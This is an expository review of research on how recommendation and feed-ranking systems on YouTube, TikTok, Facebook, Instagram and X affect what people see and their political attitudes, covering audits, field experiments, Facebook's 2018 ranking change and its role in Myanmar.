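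Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked for this path in YouTube's comment sections by tracing commenters over several years. They found that many who commented on alt-right channels, which promote white nationalism, had earlier commented only on milder ones. *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021) surveys early audits and reports that recommendations could lead from milder channels to alt-right ones.

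The comments are good evidence that some people moved towards extreme channels, but they don't show that recommendations were the cause. These people may have followed a friend's link, or looked for the channels because their views had already changed. Most viewers never comment, and those who do may be unusually committed.

Other researchers replaced human participants with sock puppets, automated accounts that pose as users. In *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), Haroon and colleagues trained each account by having it watch chosen videos, then recorded its home page and followed the trail of videos that YouTube queued up next. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues summarise such audits in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023). They conclude that blindly following recommendations leads to ideologically biased ones, though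 no study supports the most alarming early claims. Real viewers do not follow recommendations blindly, and some of these accounts had watched far more extreme material than any real user does.

Milli and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues (2023) studied real people's browsing records and found that viewers often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Other studies of browsing records found that people do not watch more radical videos as a session goes on, and that those who watch radical videos tend to seek out similar material elsewhere. These findings suggest that demand for extreme videos comes from the viewers.

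The records contain the videos that people clicked on, but not the ones that YouTube offered and people ignored. People may also have subscribed to a channel after YouTube recommended it. *Deradicalizing YouTube* cites a study in which most viewers of far-right videos arrived from search, the home page or an outside website instead of a chain of recommendations. But YouTube's recommender also fills the home page, so viewers who arrived from there may still have followed a recommendation.

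### Separating the viewer from the recommender

Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried to resolve the disagreement by combining browsing records with automated accounts. They drew 125 viewing histories, recorded between October 2021 and December 2022, from a panel of nearly 88,000 Americans. Thirty-two were centrist and 93 came from a far-right cluster that made up only about 1% of histories. They oversampled this cluster because heavy viewers of extreme videos would otherwise have been too rare to study.

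For each real person's viewing history, four logged-in accounts watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos in that history. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the home page. Any difference between the first account and the others must come from the real person's choices, apart from some randomness in what YouTube recommends.

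The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person had. The gap was small for centrists and larger for more partisan viewers. The videos did not become more extreme as the accounts kept following recommendations.

In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations essentially disappeared from the sidebar within 30 videos but lasted longer on the home page, especially for accounts with a long far-right history. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewers' preferences mostly determine what they watch, and that the recommender has, if anything, a moderating effect.

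An invented example shows how both this and the sock-puppet audits can be right. Suppose a far-right viewer picks far-right videos 60% of the time. Based on that viewer's history, 30% of YouTube's recommendations are far-right, compared with 1% for a centrist. The recommendations look biased next to the centrist's, because 30% is far more than 1%, but moderating next to the viewer's own choices, because 30% is half of 60%. The comparison with the viewer's choices is the better guide to whether the recommender is making this viewer's diet more extreme now. The comparison with the centrist matters more to someone who thinks YouTube should not supply a far-right diet to anyone.

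Neither comparison shows where the viewer's preferences came from. The histories come from people who had already been using YouTube, perhaps for years. If recommendations gave somebody a taste for far-right videos in 2017, that taste appears in the experiment as the viewer's own. The models in which tastes drift towards whatever a system shows describe this process. The result is also an average, so it cannot establish what happened to one person, which a court may have to decide in the lawsuit over the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo.

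YouTube also substantially changed its recommendation algorithm in 2019, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues say this may have affected how often it recommends highly partisan videos. They limit their conclusion to the period since then. The comments that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues traced go back years earlier, so both groups may be right about the system they studied.

### TikTok and short video

TikTok gives viewers less to choose from. It plays one video after another, and people mostly express a preference by watching, swiping away, liking or following. This makes it harder to separate the effects of viewers' choices from those of the ranking system, and makes audit results depend heavily on how the automated accounts behave.

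In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts passively watched a large number of partisan election videos, but their recommendations did not become meaningfully political. The main study therefore added active searches, using 25 accounts posing as people in their early twenties. *AutoLike* (2025) describes an earlier study in which TikTok personalised between 30% and 50% of videos, with likes and follows having the most influence. An audit whose accounts only watch videos could therefore miss a political effect that a platform has for users who like and follow.

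*TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) is the largest of the recent audits. It ran 323 experiments between April and November 2024 with accounts in Texas, New York and Georgia, which watched about 394,000 videos. Each account first watched partisan videos, and the audit then recorded what TikTok recommended. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.8% more recommendations matching their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more videos from the opposing party.

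Researchers can give automated accounts on both sides the same viewing habits, so the skew is unlikely to come from Republicans and Democrats using TikTok differently during the test. It could still come from other users' behaviour, if Republican videos drew more engagement that year, or from a deliberate choice at TikTok.

*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used 68 accounts controlled by language models, which can react to each video more as a person would. On most topics, TikTok quickly shifted to showing the accounts popular, safe material. On American politics, it gradually showed them more videos opposing their own stance, whereas earlier studies had found a push to the right. The researchers suggest that events in the United States may explain the drift.

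Seeing more videos from the other side doesn't necessarily help with echo chambers, because such a video may be a fair argument or a provocation, and may persuade some viewers while hardening others. An automated account can record that TikTok showed the video, but not how it affects people's attitudes.

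## Field experiments on whether feeds change beliefs

Researchers usually need a platform's help to change the feeds of randomly chosen users, and companies rarely give it, as CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) notes. Researchers without that help have paid people to change their own settings or to install browser extensions that rearrange the posts.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

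Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with 17 outside academics on experiments during the 2020 US presidential election. The academics took no money from Meta, which could not block publication. Michael Wagner, a professor who monitored the project, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023).

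Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one on Facebook and Instagram. A companion experiment on Facebook hid all reshared posts. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, demoted all content from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. The table shows where the posts people saw on Facebook came from.

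| Facebook feed | Like-minded sources | Opposing sources |
|---|---|---|
| Normal ranking | 53.7% | 20.7% |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% |
| No reshares | 51.1% | 19.7% |
| Like-minded sources demoted | 36.2% | 27.9% |

On Facebook, the chronological feed contained over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources but about half as much uncivil content. People with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms and more on TikTok and YouTube. Without reshares, people saw less political news.

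Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarisation, political knowledge, or how far apart people were on the issues. Hiding reshares did not change polarisation either. It may have slightly reduced people's knowledge of recent news, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers weighted the sample to resemble Facebook's users.

Nyhan and colleagues measured eight main outcomes in 23,377 participants, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero, and the researchers could rule out an effect of 0.12 SD on any of them. The experiment was large enough to detect a change in affective polarisation as small as 0.019 SD.

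They suggest several reasons for the result. Political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw, and news 6.7%, so even a large change in the feed is a small change in someone's political information. Persuasion is also hard in the middle of a presidential campaign. And when participants with altered feeds saw a like-minded post, they were more likely to engage with it than people with normal feeds were.

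Another limitation is that Nyhan and colleagues, for ethical reasons, reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it, and a reduction may not undo the effects of years of exposure. They found no sign that the effect of the reduction varied with how long people had been on Facebook, but this is a weak check because even someone who joined in 2018 had already seen two years of ranked posts.

### Emergency changes during the experiment

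Meta also changed its normal ranking during the experiment. After the election, it made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible while claims of voter fraud were spreading. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Guess and colleagues did not report these changes, although the changes affected the ranked feed used for comparison.

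Using a separate set of Meta data, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the share of Facebook news views going to untrustworthy content fell by about 24% after the election. Guess and colleagues had reported that such content was 40.9% less common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. The emergency changes might therefore account for much of that gap.

The emergency changes probably don't explain the whole gap between the two feeds. If the level of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed is set at 100, the level in the ranked feed was about 59. If the emergency changes cut the ranked figure by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them, still below 100. The changes also covered only about half of the three months, so this correction may be too large. On the other hand, Bagchi and colleagues used a different definition of untrustworthy news, and a surge of election rumours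 may have hidden part of the drop that Meta's changes caused.

The dispute also matters, though less, for the findings about attitudes. If the ranked feed was unusually clean that autumn, the experiment compared a chronological feed with a better ranking than people normally get, and it could have missed harm that the usual ranking does. The editors of *Science*, which had published the paper, wrote in an editorial that Meta's emergency measures may have swayed the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in the paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That general caution was fair, but readers could not have learned from it that the system changed halfway through.

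Repeating the experiment cannot settle the matter. Munger notes in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Instagram moved to a much more heavily algorithmic feed after the experiment ended, so a new study would test a different product.

### Switching the ranking on

The Meta experiments took ranking away from people who had used it for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when people start using it. The researchers did not need X's help, because users could already choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. They paid 4,965 active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Beforehand, 76% had been using the ranked feed, the default, and 24% the chronological one. Some people therefore switched ranking on, others switched it off, and the rest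 kept their existing feed and served as comparisons.

| Change compared with people who kept their old feed | Switched ranking on | Switched ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative opinions on policy and current news (index) | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD |
| Prioritises issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
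| Lacks a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation (index) | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |

All the figures in the middle column except the last are statistically distinguishable from zero, but none in the right-hand column are. The effect seems to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views largely unchanged, though the sample was too small to establish this reliably.

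Gauthier and colleagues think the effect is lopsided because ranking changes whom people follow. By the end, 11.7% of people who had switched ranking on followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. For people who had spent the seven weeks with ranking, the chronological feed would also contain 60% more posts by conservative accounts, so someone who then switched ranking off would keep seeing those posts.

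This could explain why the chronological feed changed so little in Meta's experiment. Its participants had used ranked feeds for years and would have kept following the accounts that the ranking had led them to. Experiments in which people leave a platform fit this explanation, because leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. In another, from 2020, leaving Facebook reduced support for Trump, but the result missed the threshold that the researchers set in advance.

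The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Nobody in the X experiment switched ranking on and then off again, so the lasting effect is inferred from two different groups of people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed themselves were older, better educated and heavier users of X. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but people who seek out that setting may also differ in personality, which nobody measured.

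The explanation also doesn't account for all of Meta's results. Nyhan and colleagues cut like-minded content by a third by demoting posts from friends, pages and groups that people were already connected to. If followed accounts kept people's opinions in place, seeing much less of them should have had some effect. The cut may have been too small, or most of those accounts may have been friends who seldom posted about politics.

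### A by-product or a choice

Gauthier and colleagues' experiment shows that X's ranking moved opinions to the right but cannot show whether anybody wanted it to. Elon Musk had owned the company for more than six months by the time of the experiment, and he publicly endorsed Trump a year later.

Huszár and colleagues found a tilt in data from 2020, two years before Musk bought Twitter, so it is hard to argue that he created it. He may have increased it, but comparing the two studies can't show whether he did, because one counted how many people legislators' posts reached and the other classified all the posts in a feed.

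Gauthier and colleagues' figures also show how a rule that ignores politics could tilt a feed. News organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feeds and 11.3% in the ranked ones. The share from liberal outlets fell from 8.5% to 3.7%, and the share from conservative outlets fell from 3.2% to 1.3%. Both shares fell by a little over half, but liberal outlets lost more percentage points because they started with a larger share. Activists on the left and right each gained about three percentage points.

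The tilt probably has other sources too, since conservative posts of all kinds rose from 14.6% to 17.1% of the feed while liberal ones rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. A company may also have political reasons for demoting news. A better test would compare liberal and conservative posts for which the system predicts the same engagement. If the conservative posts still ranked higher, engagement alone could not explain the tilt. Only X could run this test, because no one else has the predictions for 2023.

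### Moving hostile posts

Switching between a ranked and a chronological feed changes many things at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only the position of posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility between the parties, using a browser extension to move them up or down people's feeds on X. The experiment involved 1,256 American users in the summer of 2024, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*.

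Researchers usually measure affective polarisation with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). After ten days with fewer hostile posts, polarisation was about 2.1 degrees lower. Milli and colleagues' audit found that engagement ranking selects more hostile posts, so the two studies suggest that engagement ranking makes people slightly colder towards their opponents. But Gauthier and colleagues found no such effect when people switched on the whole engagement ranking, and Meta's chronological feed halved uncivil content without reducing affective polarisation. Hostile posts may affect polarisation only when little else about the feed changes, or their effect may be too small to detect among the effects of other changes.

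### Ranking posts to bridge divides

A much larger experiment tested whether other rankings could reduce polarisation for longer. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues held a competition for new ranking systems, chose three winners and added two of their own. Several of the five use *bridging-based ranking*, which promotes posts likely to appeal to people on both sides of a divide. The five systems worked like this:

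- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that a classifier rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same, but also moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with others that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable and interesting.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ones that cut across expectations, such as a liberal taking a typically conservative position.
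- *Add News* inserted stories from 95 credible news sources across the political spectrum, matched to the user's interests.

A browser extension applied one of these systems, or none, to each participant's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds on a desktop computer. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 US presidential election, with 9,386 participants. Everyone's posts passed through the researchers' server and arrived after the same half-second delay, so that a slower feed could not reveal who was receiving the treatment or discourage them from using the feed.

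Averaged over the five systems, the researchers' index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD. On the thermometer, the gap between the parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees, as people grew warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own. Only "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" (0.042 SD) and "Add News" (0.044 SD) had clear effects individually. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Well-being, empathy for the other side and support for political violence did not measurably change. Neither did news knowledge, even among people who got extra news.

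An effect this small could be due to chance. Stray and colleagues had ten primary outcomes, and if none of their systems had any effect, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one result passing the usual 5% test, assuming the outcomes were independent. However, the estimates for all five systems were in the direction of less polarisation, and the effect is close in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues found. The agreement among the five systems is weaker evidence than five separate experiments would provide, because the researchers compared them all with the same control group. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for the week needed to count as participants, and there were only 3,739 responses to the final survey. Dropout did not differ noticeably between the groups, so it probably did not bias the comparison, but it made the estimates less precise.

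The experiment also tested the common assumption that a calmer feed necessarily reduces engagement. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. If X tunes its ranking for time spent, it had evidently not found the best setting, at least for these users on desktop. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (0.038 SD), mainly those given Add News or Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that these two systems may have removed posts people valued. Adopting Add News might therefore make a platform's users less polarised but also slightly reduce their enjoyment of the site.

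### A bedtime reminder that kept people watching

In all these experiments, researchers treat the ranking as something they can set, but the platform's system keeps learning from users' reactions, including their reactions to the intervention. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes what looks like a real case of auto-induced distributional shift, in which a campaign to get people off an app made them use it more.

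The app is one of China's largest for short videos, with over 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, the company had 28 celebrities record short, friendly messages telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. For one week, it raised the scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users, and stopped the boost once a user had received one reminder. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

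Night-time use rose by 14.75% during the campaign, and total use by 2.18%. Eight weeks after the campaign, night-time use was still 3.6% higher. Luo and colleagues argue that the system had been showing some people too few celebrity videos to detect that these viewers liked them. The bedtime reminders supplied the missing evidence, and the system then recommended more of what such viewers enjoy, including games, anime and sport. As entertainment's share of the feed grew, the share of current affairs fell by 1.8%, although people saw slightly more news videos in total because they were watching more videos overall.

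The pattern of recommendations supports this account. Categories that tended to appear alongside celebrity videos before the campaign gained the most, while livestreams, which a different system handles, gained no viewing time. But the effect is suspiciously large. Only 18.5% of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others, so if the reminders caused the whole increase, each extra person reached must have nearly doubled their night-time use after one video of under thirty seconds. The share of celebrity videos in the feed rose only from 2.03% to about 2.06%. Luo and colleagues suggest that the system also got better at picking videos within each category, but they can't fully rule out the simpler explanation that people liked the app more after a celebrity had been kind to them on it.

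The study did not measure beliefs, but it shows that a company should keep measuring after an intervention ends, because the system may still act on what it learned.

### Why the results differ

The length of these field experiments does not explain much of the difference in their results. The largest effect on affective polarisation came from the shortest, Piccardi and colleagues' ten days, while three months with fewer like-minded posts had no measurable effect. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, a 2025 paper on YouTube by Liu and colleagues, reports experiments that covered part of what Meta's researchers left untested, because they gave people slanted recommendations instead of taking them away. The effects were limited. Stray and colleagues group the paper with experiments on simulated platforms, whose results they consider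 inconclusive and possibly a poor guide to real use. A brief session cannot test the models in which tastes drift over hundreds of recommendations.

The researchers' choice of questions probably matters more. Nyhan and colleagues scored most of their political measures by how well a person's views fitted their own side. If a feed pushed Democrats and Republicans equally far to the right, Republicans would score higher and Democrats lower, and the average would not change. Gauthier and colleagues scored opinions from liberal to conservative, so they could detect such a push. They also asked about developing news, and views on that may be easier to change than feelings about the parties. The shift they found seems to have come mostly from one side, so Nyhan and colleagues' measures would have caught only part of it.

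The platforms also differ, since politics takes up a small part of Facebook but about half the posts in the X feeds that Gauthier and colleagues studied were political. A ranking system that favours political activists therefore has more political posts to choose from on X.

Like ordinary A/B tests, all these experiments miss effects on the whole network. People on Meta's chronological feed, for instance, still saw what their friends had found through the ranked one. Platforms also train their systems on everyone's data, so one group's reactions can alter the other group's feed. Luo and colleagues note that this would make their estimates too low. Stray and colleagues expect their systems to reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted them for everyone, because people who see calmer posts share calmer posts, and writers would have a reason to produce them. That seems likely at first, but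 writers could learn to write attacks that a classifier labels as compassionate.

Outside researchers may be able to test such effects on open platforms. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers can run their own ranking systems on Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders replace parts of it. In principle, researchers could give some whole communities one ranking and the rest another, though Bluesky's users may not resemble Facebook's.

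### Small effects on millions of people

The measured effects, such as becoming 1.5 degrees warmer towards the other party, are too small to notice in any one person. Stray and colleagues cite a review in which other attempts to reduce polarisation, mostly single sessions, achieved an average gain of 5.4 degrees. But it is unclear how long those gains last, and it isn't possible to put a whole country through a session, whereas a platform can change every user's feed at once and keep it changed.

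Small shifts in opinion can also add up across people. If a million users like those in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment switched ranking on, about 55,000 more would call the Trump investigations unacceptable. A campaign would pay a great deal for that, although party loyalty did not change in seven weeks and the effect on votes is unknown. Shifts matter most when they go in the same direction, as they did on X. Shifts from a left-leaning platform and a right-leaning one might partly cancel out.

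It is much less clear that the effects add up over time. Piccardi and colleagues found an effect of 2.1 degrees after ten days, and Stray and colleagues found 1.5 after six months. The two experiments used different rankings, but if effects accumulated steadily, the longer one should have found a much larger effect. Stray and colleagues think six months was long enough for people to settle into a new level. Affective polarisation in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so the rise began long before ranked feeds existed. A better ranking might produce a one-time reduction equal to two and a half years of that increase.

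## Facebook's 2018 ranking change and Myanmar as case histories

Case histories can sometimes show what a company knew about an effect and when it found out, which field experiments can't. The two cited most often both concern Facebook. In 2018, the company changed its ranking to bring friends closer together, and its own researchers later warned that the change was rewarding outrage. In Myanmar, the military and radical Buddhist nationalists used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, before and during the mass killings of 2017. Much of the evidence comes from the Facebook Papers, internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed to the US Congress in 2021.

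### What Facebook wanted from the change

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its ranking would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing* (Mosseri, 2018) described the aim as helping people connect more and consume less media alone. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He predicted that the change would reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

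The company also had a less publicised motive. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, report that comments, likes and reshares fell through 2017, and that people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Staff never worked out why, but suspected that professional video was part of the problem. They feared that users might eventually leave. In a training video, one employee gave both motives, neither of which was to make politics angrier: Facebook had an ethical duty not to turn its users into zombies, and people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

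### Thirty points for a comment

Facebook measured the success of the change with a points system:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents, gives the value of a comment in January 2018 as 15 to 30 points, depending on the comment's length.

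A BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" shows what this rewarded. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. If every comment counted as significant and every share came without text, the post earned 16,000 × 30 + 13,000 × 5 = 545,000 points before the multipliers. A post that drew only likes would have needed 545,000 of them to match it.

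Before settling on the weights, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, according to a news report carried by KEYT. Respondents cared more about who they interacted with than about the type of interaction. That supports the multipliers for friends better than it supports valuing a comment at 30 likes. After the change, Facebook's researchers found that posts from close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users, but concluded that the harm from rewarding comments and reshares outweighed these benefits.

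The change mostly worked as a business decision. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Many users surveyed that summer, however, felt that the quality of their feeds had declined.

### What publishers and political parties learned

In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that the new ranking favoured divisive posts and that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". He had a commercial reason to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook data scientists cited his complaint in a memo in which they warned of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. In other internal memos, staff noted that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually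 common among reshared posts.

In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that political parties had complained to the company about the 2018 ranking change. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Parties in Taiwan and India had similar complaints.

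Models of writers who follow a ranking predict this, and the Polish account usefully compares the same party before and after the ranking change. But it is one team's estimate, not a count of posts, and a party that has turned nasty has a reason to blame Facebook. If the party also became more negative on other platforms, Polish politics may simply have become more bitter. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but that rise began in autumn 2017, before the ranking change and just after clashes over Catalan independence.

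Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes an outside study which found that local Republican parties' posts got about twice as many shares in total as local Democratic parties' posts in the first half of 2019, although the Democrats posted more. The researchers thought a ranking change might have caused the difference, but they too found it difficult to be sure. Republican leaders had complained to Facebook in June 2018, and Donald Trump's former digital strategist Brad Parscale believed the company was using the change to hold back conservative videos.

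None of these reports measures whether readers' attitudes changed. In 2020, Meta's academic partners hid reshared posts from randomly chosen users and found no measurable change in affective polarisation. The internal researchers could still be right about what content spreads through reshares and what political parties write, because the experiment could not detect a change in the parties' behaviour.

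### Which fixes Facebook adopted

Facebook's data scientists proposed several remedies. In April 2019, one suggested reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. The team later focused on "downstream MSI", a part of the ranking that promoted a post if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for health and civic posts reduced false content. Facebook adopted the change in spring 2020.

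Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other topics. According to her April 2020 memo, he was open to testing it but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". The researchers thought MSI gave too much weight to angry comments and reshares. That condition was hard to meet because a remedy that reduced such comments and reshares would tend to lower MSI even if it improved the feed.

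Facebook also changed how it weighted engagement. An employee warned in April 2019 that political figures were exploiting anger reactions, according to a report hosted by Canal Meio, and by September 2020 Facebook had cut the value of a reaction emoji from 5 points to between 0 and 2. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said the downsides of using engagement for topics such as politics outweighed the benefits.

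Facebook has never accepted that the 2018 change divided people. Its spokesman Andy Stone said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, but the researchers had made the narrower claim that the ranking rewarded outrage. Another spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said Facebook had tested several versions before launch and kept updating the formula. Backstrom said people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, so the company employs a team to limit the damage.

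Outsiders can't fully judge Zuckerberg's decision from the published accounts. Hagey and Horwitz report that the tests reduced false content, but they give no figures for the reduction or for the loss of engagement. Haugen chose which documents to copy, and journalists chose which to quote. Many of the people who wrote the documents worked on teams whose job was to look for harm. Gizmodo, which published some of the documents, calls them "unfiltered, if fragmented".

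### A deliberate campaign on an indifferent system

In 2009, fewer than 1% of people in Myanmar had a smartphone or home internet, according to *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned from the consultancy BSR. By January 2018, about 20 million of the country's 53 million people used Facebook, roughly as many as used the internet. In August 2017, the security forces began a campaign against the Rohingya in Rakhine State that killed thousands and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh.

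Much of the propaganda against the Rohingya was deliberate. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) traces thousands of hateful posts from the second half of 2017 to a network of 43 Facebook Pages with ties to the military. Some military propaganda appeared on pages that looked like independent news or opinion. Such campaigns began before Facebook was widely used in Myanmar. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018) describes one in 2012 that used publications, public statements and rallies to stir up hatred before two waves of violence.

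A ranked feed could give the propagandists a larger audience. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) cites research by Victoire Rio, a digital rights specialist, who found that accounts apparently linked to the military and to nationalist groups used clickbait headlines, asked openly for likes and shares, and tagged many people in each post. These tactics draw the kinds of reactions that move a post up in an engagement-based ranking, so they can work even if no one at Facebook shares the military's aims.

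Some publishers spread the same rumours for money. Facebook's Instant Articles programme, which came to Myanmar in 2016, let publishers earn advertising revenue from articles people read inside Facebook. Of the ten websites with the most Facebook engagement in Myanmar, six were legitimate news media in 2015, two in 2017 and none in 2018. Rio told Amnesty International that some of the clickbait sites that replaced them belonged to business people with no political motive, including supporters of the civilian governing party. A false story could therefore start with an officer who wanted people to believe it, then spread further because a website owner wanted clicks and Facebook's system used predicted clicks to rank posts.

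People who opposed hateful posts on Facebook may have helped spread them. After a false rape accusation on the site set off deadly riots in Mandalay in July 2014, Facebook supported a local peace campaign by releasing stickers that users could attach to hateful posts, with messages such as "Think before you share". Matt Schissler, an academic then working in Yangon, said the algorithm treated the stickers as a sign that people enjoyed the posts, and so made the posts more popular. Schissler was observing from outside the company, but a Facebook employee described the same flaw in December 2019, writing that a comment saying you hate something can count as a positive signal.

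### How much ranking contributed

The three best-known reports on Facebook in Myanmar agree about the propaganda and the poor moderation, but not about ranking:

| | Propaganda | Moderation | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Human Rights Council | Authorities helped hate speech to thrive | Slow and ineffective | No finding |
| BSR | A minority used Facebook to incite violence | Needed more Burmese staff and stricter enforcement | No finding, but advised research into how hate speech spreads |
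| Amnesty International | Military and nationalists were the main originators | Wholly inadequate | Actively amplified hatred |

The UN mission called the role of social media "significant" but said that the extent to which Facebook posts had led to violence still needed to be examined. According to Time, the mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, had gone further in March 2018, when he spoke of a "determining role". Neither statement is evidence about ranking. Christopher Sidoti, another member, later told Amnesty International that the mission had no information about how the algorithms worked. He now thinks the algorithms increase the company's liability.

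The mission itself reported a post to Facebook that called a human rights defender a traitor and had drawn comments urging people to kill him. Facebook replied four times that the post did not break its rules, and removed it weeks later only after the mission went through a personal contact. In mid-2014, the company had one Burmese-speaking moderator for the country. With moderation this weak, a chronological feed would also have contained plenty of hatred.

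BSR used a UN framework that distinguishes companies that cause a harm from those that contribute to it and those with only a direct link to it through their products. Because users had posted the incitement, BSR concluded that Facebook had a direct link to it but did not cause or contribute to it. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a commentary on an international law blog, argues that the assessment sidestepped the difficult questions the UN mission had raised. If ranking gave incitement a larger audience, "contribute" seems the better word. BSR also reached its conclusion before anyone had done the research it recommended. But it found that most people in Myanmar shared posts by copying and pasting the text, so they would have passed on many rumours by hand under any ranking, although Facebook still ranked each copy.

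Amnesty International had access to the Facebook Papers, unlike the two earlier investigations. Its best evidence from Myanmar is an internal inquiry in 2020 into a video by Wirathu, an anti-Rohingya monk whom Facebook had banned two years earlier. More than 70% of the views came from "chaining", in which Facebook automatically plays a recommended video after the previous one ends, so Facebook's recommendations supplied most of the audience for someone it had banned. The figure is less remarkable than it looks, because chaining accounted for 53% of all the time that people in Myanmar spent on Facebook video. The figure also covers only one video, three years after the killings.

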